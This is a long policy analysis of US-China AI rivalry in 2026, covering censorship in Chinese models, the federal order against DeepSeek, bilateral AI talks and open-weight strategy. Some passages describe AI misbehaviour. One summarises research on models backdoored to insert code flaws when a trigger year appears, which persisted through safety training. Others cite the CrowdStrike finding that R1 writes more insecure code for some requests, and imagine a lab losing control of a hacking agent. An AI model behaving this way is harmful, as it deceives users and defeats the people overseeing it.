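Censorship can affect a model's work on other subjects. In 2025, the American security company CrowdStrike ran the weights of DeepSeek's R1 on its own machines and asked the model to write code. About 19 per cent of the code ordinarily had serious security flaws, but the figure rose to about 27 per cent when the request was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike suggested that the increase might have been an unintended side effect of training the model to follow the Communist Party's line, and did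 not conclude that DeepSeek had planted the flaws. A buyer who tested the model only on neutral requests would not have noticed the increase.

*Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) measured refusals using 145 questions about Chinese politics. DeepSeek's model refused 36 per cent and Baidu's ERNIE Bot 32 per cent, while OpenAI's GPT and Meta's Llama refused less than 3 per cent. CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives four times as often as the American models did. Refusals are visible, but a reader who doesn't know the subject may not recognise these narratives as misleading.

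Open weights make such faults easier to find and correct. Perplexity could retrain R1 to answer questions about Tiananmen because the model's weights are open, but a criminal can also use them to retrain it to answer questions about explosives.

### The order against DeepSeek and proposals for wider bans

American officials also worry about relying on Chinese models, even when no criminal is involved. On 24 July 2026, the Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove them from their systems, according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI From Their Systems* (2026). News reports of the order appeared in October. The order covers DeepSeek and its affiliates, not Chinese AI in general. It also covers products that other companies developed using DeepSeek's technology, so an American contractor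 could lose a sale because of a model inside its software. Agencies can ask for exceptions, and the order does not apply to their national security systems.

The department used a 2018 law on risks in federal supply chains. Under it, a council of agencies reviews a supplier, using some secret information, and recommends whether to exclude it. Homeland Security then decides for civilian agencies, the Defense Department for the military, and the director of national intelligence for the intelligence agencies (Inside Government Contracts, *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act*, 2025).

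The government has said little publicly about its reasons. EconoTimes' *DHS Orders DeepSeek Removal From Federal Civilian Agency Systems* (2026) reports that the government cited a risk to sensitive information, while the BBC, as relayed in Slashdot's *US Bans DeepSeek From Government Use* (2026), reported that the department had not specified the threats. The risk is clear when an official types a confidential memo into DeepSeek's app, because the text goes to the company's servers. That risk is a much weaker reason to ban running the same model on an agency's own offline computers.

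The better argument against a downloaded model is that nobody can fully check it. In 2024 Anthropic researchers trained models that wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. A developer could in principle hide something similar in weights it releases. No public evidence suggests that DeepSeek has done so. An American developer could do it too, but an American agency could more easily investigate and punish a company in California.

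A spokesperson for China's Ministry of Commerce replied on 20 October, accusing Washington of discrimination and of "overstretching the concept of national security", the complaint Xi had made in July. The ministry also said that Chinese AI companies provide safe services and obey the laws of the countries where they operate (Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026)). It described the order as a measure against products from "Chinese companies", which makes the order sound broader than it is.

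Governments commonly restrict the software on their own computers, and Chinese authorities had told users to uninstall Anthropic's models by July. The ministry's complaint would be stronger against a ban on private use. MacCarthy described several moves toward such a ban in the same month. Two House committees were investigating the risks of Chinese models, and some state attorneys general wanted Congress to ban them from all government devices. The industry analyst Paul Triolo had listed legal routes for a presidential order, including procurement rules, emergency economic powers and a ban limited to critical infrastructure.

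The State Department was also instructing American embassies to warn other countries about Chinese models. MacCarthy doubts that Washington could organise a worldwide boycott of them like its campaign against Huawei's network equipment, because foreign governments had just seen how quickly American models could become unavailable.

A wide ban would also be expensive for American companies that use Chinese models. Airbnb reportedly uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer service, and MacCarthy says Perplexity, DoorDash, the coding tool Cursor and the legal software company Harvey also use Chinese models. One analyst estimates that Chinese open models accounted for more than a third of business use through OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many models.

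MacCarthy would instead have independent auditors test every model, including Chinese open-weight ones, for risks in hacking, biological weapons and loss of human control. Cloud companies and sites such as Hugging Face could host only models that passed. This would treat American and Chinese developers alike and would keep most ordinary American companies from using a model that failed. Criminals could still download the weights from a site in another country.

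### What Trump and Xi agreed in September

Trump and Xi discussed AI guardrails in Beijing in May but signed nothing (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). The first formal AI dialogue took place in September during trade talks in New York, and Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) carried the Chinese announcement. Vice Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Bessent led the two sides, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV.

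Before his summit with Xi in Washington that week, Trump wrote that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is", and that China felt the same (Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026)). Xi nevertheless urged safeguards to keep AI under human control, according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026).

The two governments then published almost identical statements, which ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes. They said they had set up a dialogue to exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI, would hold another exchange in November, and would create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House also announced that the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026)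 reported, but the Chinese statement still calls it AI.

Neither statement is a treaty. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement and that American officials had announced plans for the incident line before the presidents met.

A near miss in the spring suggests what such a line might be for. Wang Zhiyuan (2026), in *中美AI具体谈了什么？*, recounts a CNN story of 18 September about American special forces in the Middle East. An intelligence analyst had used a chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship, and the resulting report wrongly concluded that the ship was taking nuclear components to Iran. Aircraft were already in the air when a senior analyst reread the report and stopped the planned boarding. The Pentagon declined to comment, and China's foreign ministry said it did not know about the incident.

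Wang suspects that this story led to the incident channel, since the trade teams met two days after CNN's report. The timing fits, but plans for an AI dialogue were public by July, so the report cannot have started the process. A hotline might not have helped with the ship either, because a navy rarely announces a boarding in advance. The governments also agreed in September to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Those would probably be more useful in such a case.

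The AI channel is better suited to an accident like the attack on Hugging Face. If a Chinese laboratory lost control of an agent and it began breaking into American computers, a prompt warning could help the victims and persuade Washington that Beijing had not ordered the attack. But officials have not explained publicly who will staff the channel or what happens after an alert (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)). Wang reports that the two countries disagree over who decides whether an incident is a serious threat to national security, and that China is unwilling to let Washington set the threshold alone.

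After the September meeting, people close to the Chinese negotiators described what they wanted to settle in November. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* lists three aims:

- a shared way of classifying AI risks, including a definition of "major risk";
- rules on which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what follows if a government fails to report;
- a broader exchange in which China takes a full part and more countries have a say.

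An incident channel can do less about open-weight models. If a gang in a third country fine-tuned Kimi K3.1 Pro and used it against American hospitals, Washington could tell Beijing, and Moonshot might help investigators understand how the model behaves. But Moonshot would not know who the gang was, and neither government could switch the model off. Any agreement about open-weight models would therefore have to deal mainly with what happens before release.

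### The November meeting and the subjects left out

Bessent seemed to have this in mind in a speech in New York on 10 November. He predicted that the two governments would compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep people in charge (ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). He also wanted to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems".

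Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC that they both thought it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day, he spoke against strong regulation of AI.

Bessent was more definite on his return, saying the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not launch major military operations by itself (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). This would go beyond the understanding Xi reached with President Biden in November 2024, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons.

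The Chinese account is vaguer. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to remain "under human control", but it does not mention a military pledge. Beijing may have accepted the pledge and chosen not to publicize it, or Bessent may have read a firm commitment into a general remark. Without a joint text, outsiders cannot tell how far the presidents committed themselves.

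It is also unclear whether the formal dialogue promised for November took place. By early December, neither government appears to have announced that it did, or to have published any risk categories, testing standards or reporting rules. A caption with Gilad Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), published in Caixin on 24 November, still described the session as due that month. Abiri proposed that the dialogue next address what developers must do before they release a system.

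The two governments agree that criminals and terrorists should not get dangerous AI, although the AI passages of their September statements mention neither group. Xie said the talks aimed to "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI". China's 2025 safety framework warned that terrorists could use AI to learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and the American AI Action Plan gave a similar warning about malicious actors and pathogens. China's October draft export controls would ban exporting AI that generates malicious code. Agreeing on this requires little compromise, because neither government wants to arm gangs or terrorists.

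Neither government has publicly promised not to use AI to hack the other. Washington fears that Chinese intelligence will use American models, and Beijing fears that Washington will use Mythos against China. The day after the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent spoke of "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks and called America's technological lead the best defence.

The talks have also left out access to each other's technology. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, made clear in September that they would not cover chip export controls, according to Wang. The statements that followed contain nothing about Chinese access to American models or American restrictions on Chinese ones. In its reply to the DeepSeek order, China's Ministry of Commerce urged Washington to lift the restrictions and to "make good use" of the AI dialogue, so Beijing may want to raise the subject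 there. Leaving it out has probably made the talks easier to start. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, with tariffs as the main unresolved issue.

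## What each offer gives other countries

Most governments cannot build a frontier model, so they have to buy, rent or adapt someone else's, usually an American or Chinese one. The United States and China excluded that trade from their autumn talks, and other countries did not take part. Many governments have adopted technology from both countries. A single ministry may pay for an American chatbot, train a local-language model on top of Alibaba's Qwen, and run that model on Nvidia chips.

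### Who uses which models

Chinese developers lead in downloads of open-weight models, while American companies probably still lead in paid services. A Stanford analysis covered by The Decoder found that Chinese developers accounted for 17.1 per cent of downloads from Hugging Face between August 2024 and August 2025, against 15.8 per cent for American ones. Hugging Face's spring report (2026) put the Chinese share at 41 per cent over the previous year.

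Growth explains some of that difference, but the two figures may also be shares of different totals. Models from individuals and scattered groups with no clear home country get about half of all downloads from the site. If the Stanford total includes these models and the later one doesn't, 17 per cent on the first measure would be about 34 per cent on the second, even with no growth.

Download counts also don't reliably measure use. One downloaded copy can serve a million patients, and an automated test may fetch the same file every night. According to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), models with under a billion parameters account for 83 per cent of all-time downloads, and no model from 2026 had reached the top 25 by August. The totals therefore provide little information about very large models such as Kimi K3.

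Lambert and Brand (2026) avoid part of this problem by following about 1,500 leading open language models. In their data, Chinese models overtook American ones in the summer of 2025 and had widened the gap by March 2026. They also count derivatives, the new models that other people make from an existing one. Luong (2026) told a US congressional commission in *Two Loops* that Qwen alone had more than 100,000 derivatives on Hugging Face by March. A derivative may be a serious national project or just a compressed copy, so the count overstates how much serious work builds on any popular model.

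The estimate that Chinese open models handle over a third of business use on OpenRouter comes closer to measuring work done. But OpenRouter attracts developers who like to switch between models, and the estimate leaves out companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic.

American services have many foreign customers. OpenAI reported 800 million weekly ChatGPT users in October 2025. Anthropic reportedly has more than 300,000 business customers and says its revenue from Europe, the Middle East and Africa grew more than ninefold in a year, according to Fortune (2026). These are the companies' own figures, and Chinese developers publish little that would allow a direct comparison.

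Microsoft, which sells a rival service, estimated in January 2026 that DeepSeek had 56 per cent of the market in Belarus, 49 per cent in Cuba and 43 per cent in Russia. OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in any of these countries. Microsoft also found DeepSeek two to four times as popular in Africa as in other regions. Price is a more likely explanation there than the absence of ChatGPT.

### A health ministry with three offers

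A hypothetical health ministry in a middle-income country wants a model to turn doctors' notes into referral letters. It expects 20 million consultations a year, each with 3,000 tokens of notes and a 500-token letter. That makes 60 billion input tokens and 10 billion output tokens a year. The prices below are invented but plausible.

An American company offers its best model through an API for $5 per million tokens in and $25 per million out:

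60,000 × $5 + 10,000 × $25 = $550,000 a year.

The ministry could instead download a Chinese model with 750 billion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the model fits on a server with eight Nvidia H200 chips, which have a combined 1,128 gigabytes of memory. During clinic hours the ministry needs about three letters a second, so it buys two servers at $350,000 each and expects them to last four years. The servers therefore cost $175,000 a year. Electricity and cooling add about $37,000 and six engineers add $300,000, for a total of about $512,000 a year.

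A full American package costs $2 million a year. It includes servers in the country, a closed model, security, staff training and software that connects the model to patient records. The ministry would have to pay for that software separately under the other two offers, so the price difference is smaller than it looks.

| | American API | American package | Chinese open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
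| Yearly cost | $550,000 | $2 million | $512,000 |
| Quality | Best available | Close to the best, adapted to the ministry | A few months behind, and the ministry adds its own safeguards |
| Where patient data go | The provider's data centre | Servers in the country, run by an American company | The ministry's own servers |
| Who can cut it off | The provider or Washington, the same day | The supplier or Washington, through support, updates and licences | Nobody, for the copy it holds |
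| What works afterwards | Nothing | The servers, and the model only if the contract allows it | Everything, until the servers wear out |

The cost comparison depends mostly on volume. With 2 million consultations, the API would cost $55,000, while the local system would still need most of its staff. With 200 million, the API would cost $5.5 million, while a local system with 20 servers and double the engineering staff would cost about $2.7 million. Renting therefore benefits small users most.

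A lag of a few months hardly matters for referral letters, as long as the model writes the local language well. The ministry should test that on its own doctors' notes, since English benchmarks don't measure it.

Keeping data in the country gives only partial protection if an American company runs the servers. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities can demand data that an American provider controls, even if the data is stored abroad.

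The ministry could also use the API every day and keep an open-weight model on one server as a reserve. This would add about $200,000 a year, including two engineers. The ministry would have to practice switching between them, because instructions written for one model often work less well with another. The reserve model doesn't have to be Chinese, since Amazon's Ergo also has open weights.

### Chips, power and staff

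In the invented case, engineers account for well over half the cost of the local system. They have to keep it running, build filters against misuse, and notice when a letter contains a wrong dose. A country that cannot hire six such engineers doesn't really have this option, even though the model is free to download.

*A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) points out that open release leaves client countries to pay for the computing. Few of them have many chips. The United States and China together control roughly 90 per cent of the world's AI computing, according to an Epoch AI estimate quoted in *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026).

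Small projects can adapt existing models to local needs with limited resources. Sunbird AI, a Ugandan non-profit, trained its Sunflower models on top of Qwen 3 to understand most of Uganda's languages. Its researchers argued that big developers serve the most widely spoken languages first and support the rest unevenly, so a team that concentrates on one region can do better. The larger Sunflower model has 32 billion parameters and fits on one good GPU. The project required technical expertise in Kampala but no approval from Washington or Beijing.

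American packages include much of what a ministry with few engineers lacks, including installation, training and support when the system fails. Countries with few engineers therefore gain the most from these packages, but they would also cope worst if Washington withdrew them. Selection for the American AI Exports Program does not guarantee an export licence, and even an importer that gets its first shipment will need more chips within a few years.

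### Europe after the loss of Fable

Anthropic was in talks to give Mythos to ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, when the order of June 2026 cut foreigners off from the company's models. The European Commission had to raise the matter with the White House instead. Britain asked for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026).

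In public the Commission was restrained. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, agreed that the new models raised serious cybersecurity concerns, but said that measures against them "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Bertuzzi, 2026, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*). China objects to American controls in much the same words, but the Commission's objection is narrower because it asks for equal treatment only for partners.

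Politicians were blunter. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and warned that if others control the infrastructure, they can unplug it. *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (Shamir, 2026) reported calls for home-grown AI from politicians as far apart as the centrist Gabriel Attal and the far-right Dutch politician Geert Wilders. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted the EU to pool computing power with Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain.

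The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) treated the order as a step towards normalising such cut-offs. It called for European computing that American companies would not monopolise. The council's full note cited Adobe, which moved to suspend its services in Venezuela in October 2019 after an order from Trump. Later that month, Adobe obtained an American licence to continue. Its Venezuelan customers, like Anthropic's foreign customers in 2026, got their service back once the American government allowed it.

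On 3 June, nine days before the order, the European Commission had proposed a package on chips, cloud computing, AI and open-source software, with a target of €422 billion in total investment over ten years. The Commission wants to triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years. Nolan notes two weaknesses. The Commission had not confirmed where the money would come from, and only about 10 per cent of cloud contracts would have to meet a strong European standard. Cristina Caffarra, an economist who campaigns for European suppliers, called the package "very feeble".

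Sandra Wachter of Oxford University doubts that Europe should try to match American models. She would rather it build smaller, efficient ones and work with like-minded countries. That is sensible advice for offices and hospitals, but it helps ENISA less, since the agency wanted Mythos to find flaws that ordinary models can't.

Europe's main developer, Mistral, is still behind the American companies, and its growth may deepen its ties to them. In July Microsoft agreed to offer European customers Mistral's models through its cloud, including on systems with no outside connection (Technology Magazine's *Microsoft and Mistral to Boost European Sovereign AI*). Nobody in America could remotely switch off a disconnected system, though its owner would still want Microsoft's updates. The Commission signed Pax Silica 13 days after the order. It is trying to depend less on the United States while becoming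 a more valuable partner to it.

### India looks for a fallback

At the AI summit in New Delhi in February, the White House promised allies "cutting-edge and sovereign AI technologies" (White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026)), and India joined the Pax Silica initiative. Jacob Helberg, who runs it, speaks of "innovation sovereignty" as an alternative to the "digital sovereignty" that some UN forums promote, according to Startmag. In practice, the American version means using American technology for national purposes, without necessarily controlling the technology itself.

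Four months later India lost access along with everyone else. It had asked Anthropic for Mythos to protect its banks and telecoms networks, and the order disrupted that request. A contract with Anthropic could not have bound the Commerce Department. Kapoor and Zutshi, two Indian analysts, concluded that India cannot rely on partnerships with AI companies alone, because the companies "are not sovereign players".

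The Indian government then went to Washington. By 25 June it was reporting that the United States had assured it that it would not abruptly deny India access to AI, according to coverage collected in OECD's *US Assures India of Continued Access to Advanced AI Technologies* (2026). Despite this assurance, India still had no access to Mythos 5 in July. The Financial Express' *India builds AI fallback amid US export curbs* (2026) attributed this to retained export restrictions, but Commerce Secretary Lutnick had formally withdrawn them for both models. A better explanation may be that Anthropic had promised to work with the US government on how it released Mythos.

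S. Krishnan, the top civil servant at India's IT ministry, said his staff had learned to test critical code with other models that were 60 to 70 per cent as capable as Mythos. Such models can probably catch many common flaws, but an attacker with a model as good as Mythos would look for the ones they miss.

Others wanted India to go further. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s model shutdown just handed India’s sovereign AI movement its strongest argument* describes proposals for a fund of 500 billion rupees (about $5 billion) a year and calls to use open models, including Chinese ones. Business Today (2026) reported that the head of the Indian developer Sarvam warned against mistaking access for ownership.

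Ownership has limits too. Sarvam trained its leading models on thousands of imported Nvidia H100s with Nvidia's software, according to another Business Today (2026) article. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst quoted there, accepts that this is dependence but calls it "the usual way technological maturity begins". He has a point, because the US government can't withdraw the finished models, though it could make new ones much harder to train.

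### The Gulf and Southeast Asia

The United Arab Emirates has gone furthest in accepting American conditions. Its main AI company, G42, removed Huawei equipment to move closer to the United States. In February 2026 G42 also proposed a system that would continuously show where its American chips are, who controls them and what they are being used for, rather than relying on occasional audits (Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement*). The country gets chips that Washington might otherwise refuse in exchange for letting Washington see how its data centres are used.

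American conditions apply mainly to hardware, so a government can meet them and still download any models it likes, including Chinese ones. In September 2025, an Abu Dhabi university and G42 released K2 Think, an open reasoning model that they had built on China's Qwen and served on American chips.

Singapore does much the same. It signed the Pax Silica Declaration at the launch, but its Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *MDDI Statement on Singapore’s Participation at the Pax Silica Summit* (2025) describes the declaration as non-binding. The month before, the national programme AI Singapore had released a version of its Southeast Asian language model based on Qwen, after building earlier versions on American models.

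The United States did not consider itself bound either. Its November rule extending chip licensing to five more countries treated Singapore, a Pax Silica member, the same as Indonesia, Malaysia and Brazil, which had all joined China's organisation, WAICO. The Philippines has gained something more concrete from joining Pax Silica, a large manufacturing hub that is now under construction.

### Countries that signed with both

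Only Kazakhstan appears on the lists of signatories for both WAICO and Pax Silica. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, from a European standards office in China, names 37 WAICO members, one fewer than China now claims. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) names 21 Pax Silica members, counting the EU, and Startmag adds Chile and Panama. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026) counts 25 signatories, so two remain unnamed and the comparison could have missed a country that joined both. But RFE/RL's *In US-China AI Race, Kazakhstan Faces Pressure To Pick A Side* also found no other country in both as of September.

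The same Kazakh minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, signed both texts. He signed the Pax Silica text in Washington on 25 June, according to the Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan Joins the Pax Silica Initiative to Develop AI Infrastructure* (2026), and the WAICO text in Shanghai three weeks later.

In August Reuters obtained a draft State Department letter that told partners to "choose deliberately" and called signing Pax Silica a commitment, not a subscription. The letter was addressed to the 35 countries that backed the separate AI Opportunity Statement. That statement, reproduced in the Japanese Foreign Ministry's *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, contains no promise to avoid Chinese initiatives. It includes plans to "expand access to AI compute" and work together on open and closed models, but no guarantee of American models or chips.

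The State Department had not sent the letter when bne IntelliNews' *Washington may force Kazakhstan to choose between competing US, China AI alliances* (2026) described it on 18 August. The draft set no penalty and did not define what counts as a conflicting commitment.

Kazakhstan kept working with China. Its academy of sciences agreed that same day to join its Chinese counterpart in building an AI platform for research, and the two countries are also developing models for managing water. Uzbekistan, which has joined only WAICO, responded more openly. Bobur Khodjaev, an aide to the president, said American companies had the most advanced chips and models while China's open models were much cheaper, "and we would like to have access to both" (Eurasianet's *US effort to pressure Central Asian states on AI development falling flat* (2026)).

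Other WAICO members have given political reasons for wanting a wider choice. Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, told the BRICS summit in July 2025 that AI must not become the privilege of a few countries. In *The race to rule AI*, the Pakistani journalist Ahmad (2025) likened the American plan to a "gated community" with entry on Washington's terms. Access under China's offer might be easier, he wrote, but Beijing's priorities could shape it, and Chinese censorship would make some governments cautious.

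Chips are Washington's best means of forcing other countries to choose a side, because data centres have to replace them every few years. Kazakhstan can resist because the United States wants its critical minerals and would weaken Pax Silica by expelling it. A small WAICO member such as Lesotho or Togo has much less to bargain with.

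## How each framing serves national strategy

Each government's position suits its country's current place in AI. The American government stresses security, and American companies have the strongest models to protect. Chinese companies have slightly weaker models that spread faster when they are free, which fits their government's emphasis on openness. Officials may have chosen their principles to suit their country's ranking, in which case the principles should change when the ranking does. The two governments may instead have lasting ideas about security, sovereignty and development, and would act much as they do now whatever their ranking.

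### Why a challenger might give its models away

A company with the best model can charge a high price because customers can't get anything as good elsewhere. Publishing the weights would end that advantage. The company's government gains from secrecy too, since it can deny the model to rivals and bargain with friends over access. A developer in second place gives up much less by publishing, because few customers will pay a high price for its model, though many will try it if it's free.

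Yang Zhilin, the founder of Moonshot, accepted this logic in March 2024, before his company had published Kimi's weights. He said that open-sourcing a leading model "would very likely be irrational" and that laggards were the ones who might do it. The quotation appears in *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026), a survey of possible motives written for the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank.

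For the Chinese state, open release also makes up for a shortage of computing power, because foreign users run the models on their own chips, often American ones that the Chinese developer could not have imported. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that China had only 5 per cent of America's computing power (Cheung and Wang, 2026, *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*). The four largest American technology companies spent at least $350 billion on AI in 2025, about nine times as much as their Chinese counterparts.

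Widespread use could also bring influence. Zhang Huibin, a Chinese law professor whom Cheung and Wang quote, expects countries that adopt the models to "naturally accept the technical standards and governance norms that come with it". *China Is Running a Different AI Race* (Osaji, 2026) argues that Beijing sees adoption as a way to achieve dominance without having the most powerful model.

Free models also put pressure on American prices. OpenAI cut the price of two models on 30 July, one of them by 80 per cent, and Hu Dingkun (2026), in the Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily, linked this to Chinese competition. It's hard to say how much Chinese competition contributed, because American companies also compete with one another and running a model gets cheaper every year. If prices keep falling, American developers will have less money to train their next models, though they may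 also win customers who could not afford their models before.

### What the companies gain

Beijing benefits from open release but didn't necessarily plan it. Kotasthane and colleagues found no evidence that the Chinese state was involved in DeepSeek's breakthrough, and the developers have their own reasons for releasing models openly.

Z.ai kept its flagship model closed in 2024 but switched to open weights after DeepSeek's R1 became famous. Li Zixuan, one of its directors, said that American customers "just don't accept your API" when the provider is Chinese. Publishing the weights lets them use the model without sending the company any data. Alibaba wants to sell cloud computing, and its chairman, Joe Tsai, expects open models to increase demand for it. Alibaba's cloud revenue grew by 34 per cent in the year to September 2025.

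Moonshot has found a way to earn money when other companies run its model on their own hardware. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) notes that the Kimi K3 licence requires large hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement. But the company has not settled internally whether to keep its models open. In May, its technicians told a visitor that the research team favoured open release while the marketing team wanted the higher revenue of a closed model, according to The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all*.

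The motives the founders give depend partly on who is asking. Liang has called open source "more of a cultural behavior than a commercial one", and Yang later described it as a mixture of belief and market strategy. On state television in August, a Moonshot employee gave only public-spirited reasons, such as letting more people enjoy the technology.

A chip shortage reduces the sales a small developer loses by publishing its model's weights. Suppose five million customers want the model, but the developer has only enough chips to serve one million. If it publishes the weights, other companies can serve the remaining four million while it still fills its own servers, though competition may force it to lower its price. A developer with enough chips for all five million would lose sales by publishing.

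Moonshot was close to this position in July. Within 48 hours of Kimi K3's launch, demand had nearly reached the limit of its computing cluster, and the company stopped accepting new consumer subscriptions, according to the state broadcaster CCTV. Moonshot published the model's weights on 27 July.

Kotasthane and colleagues nevertheless reject the shortage as the main explanation. They point out that Alibaba, which has China's largest cloud business, publishes the most models, while some smaller companies tried to keep theirs closed. They also cite reports of idle computing capacity in China. But large companies don't always publish their best models. Alibaba sold its best Qwen 3.6 model only through an API before it returned to publishing its top models with Qwen 3.8, and ByteDance keeps its flagship Doubao models closed. The shortage probably explains Moonshot's approach better than Alibaba's,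 since Alibaba has a cloud business to promote.

### Zhang's two visions

*Two Visions of Global Governance in the Age of AI* (Zhang, 2026) argues that the dispute over access comes from two ideas of international order. Yilun Zhang, who works at the Institute for China-America Studies, a Washington think tank, made the argument on 7 July 2026, less than a month after the US government's order against Anthropic. In Zhang's account, the American approach starts from security and treats advanced technology as a source of vulnerabilities, so it favours cooperation through trusted networks and control over who takes part. The Chinese approach starts from development, so it favours spreading the technology and helping more countries use it.

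Zhang's best evidence about Washington is that the problems it complains about are older than its restrictions. American companies have long distilled models themselves, and every company tries to keep unauthorised users out. But officials have begun to treat these commercial problems as security problems, as they did with Huawei, TikTok and internet-connected cars. Zhang already sees similar patterns in investment screening, supply chain security and market access, and treats AI as the latest example.

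Zhang also suggests that American AI leans towards security because demand outside the technology industry has been weak, which makes the government and the military more important customers. The essay gives no figures for this, and hundreds of thousands of businesses pay for Anthropic's models, which is evidence against the claim.

In the essay, Zhang writes that both approaches are "rooted in their respective strategic interests" and that Beijing, too, cares about control and leverage. *Conflicting views* (Khodachek and Leksyutina, 2026), published in China Daily by two Russian scholars, makes the argument with less qualification. It contrasts China's wish to widen participation with the American Genesis Mission, which combines data from national laboratories with private computing power and shares the result within trusted research communities. The comparison relies on the two governments'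 announcements, so it is better evidence of how each wants to be seen than of why it acts.

The timing gives this account some support. Beijing used the phrase "open source and openness" in 2017 and made open-source code a priority in its 2021 five-year plan, so its support for openness didn't begin as a response to the American chip controls of 2022. But China was also behind in AI in those years, and would already have had a challenger's interest in openness.

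Chinese thinking about sovereignty also makes open weights seem more compatible with security. Gu Lingyun of Peking University calls them "digital infrastructure carrying implications for sovereignty". A bank or an army that has the weights can run a model offline on secret data, and no supplier can cut off its access. The Chinese state could want open weights for this reason even if nobody abroad downloaded them.

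### Critics in both countries

Several writers contradict Zhang's picture, though none of them was replying to the essay. Sharma, an American law professor, sees free models as a way to attract customers for later sales. China financed cheap telephone networks across the developing world, which customers then found very hard to replace. In 2006, for example, the Chinese company ZTE offered Ethiopia $1.5 billion for a national network. Ethiopia got its phone service, but had to split the next contract between ZTE and Huawei to recover some bargaining power.

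She expects AI to follow the same path. The weights are free, but running them takes chips, cloud services and engineers, and China wants to supply all three. A country that has the weights also depends on the developer for the next version. Malaysia announced a "sovereign" AI system in 2025 that turned out to be DeepSeek's model on Huawei chips, then retracted the announcement within a day under American pressure.

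Sharma admits that the dependence is still shallow. Moving a Chinese model to American chips takes days, and a ministry that can switch to an American model next quarter isn't locked in. A customer who falls out with Beijing can at least keep using the model it already has. Her argument is therefore mostly a forecast. But if she is right about China's aim, China is using the promise of development to make its customers dependent.

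Hu disagrees with Zhang's other claim, that American policy starts from security. He thinks American politicians want to restrict Chinese open models partly to protect American companies whose closed models are poor value, as they did with 5G equipment, drones and robots. Hu writes for a state newspaper, but his explanation fits some proposals quite well. In July, Senator Tom Cotton asked the Commerce Department to bar every company that does business with the government from using Chinese open models, which would help American sellers whether or not it improved security. But protectionism cannot explain the June order, which took an American company's best products off the market.

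After the October export control proposals, the Chinese journalist Rong Zhihui wrote in Nanfengchuang that Chinese AI governance had entered a new stage that puts "technological sovereignty" first. That conclusion is just as hard to reconcile with Zhang's essay. By coincidence, on the day the essay appeared, Reuters had reported the talks on restricting foreign access to China's best models. Webster takes a position between Zhang's and Rong's, that Beijing hasn't yet settled how to balance development and security.

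### American efforts to revive open-weight models

Chinese success has pushed many Americans towards openness. On 24 July 2026, 32 companies and industry groups asked policymakers to support open-weight models and avoid early restrictions, according to Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026). They accepted that nobody can recall released weights, but argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They also asked officials to distinguish ordinary distillation from unlawful copying.

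The signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft, Dell, Meta and OpenAI. Most of them have a commercial reason to want free models. Nvidia sells the chips that run the models, Dell sells the servers and Microsoft rents out the computing, so all three stand to gain in the same way as Alibaba. A separate association of nearly 200 start-ups asked the government not to restrict Chinese open models at all, because its members depend on the models' low prices.

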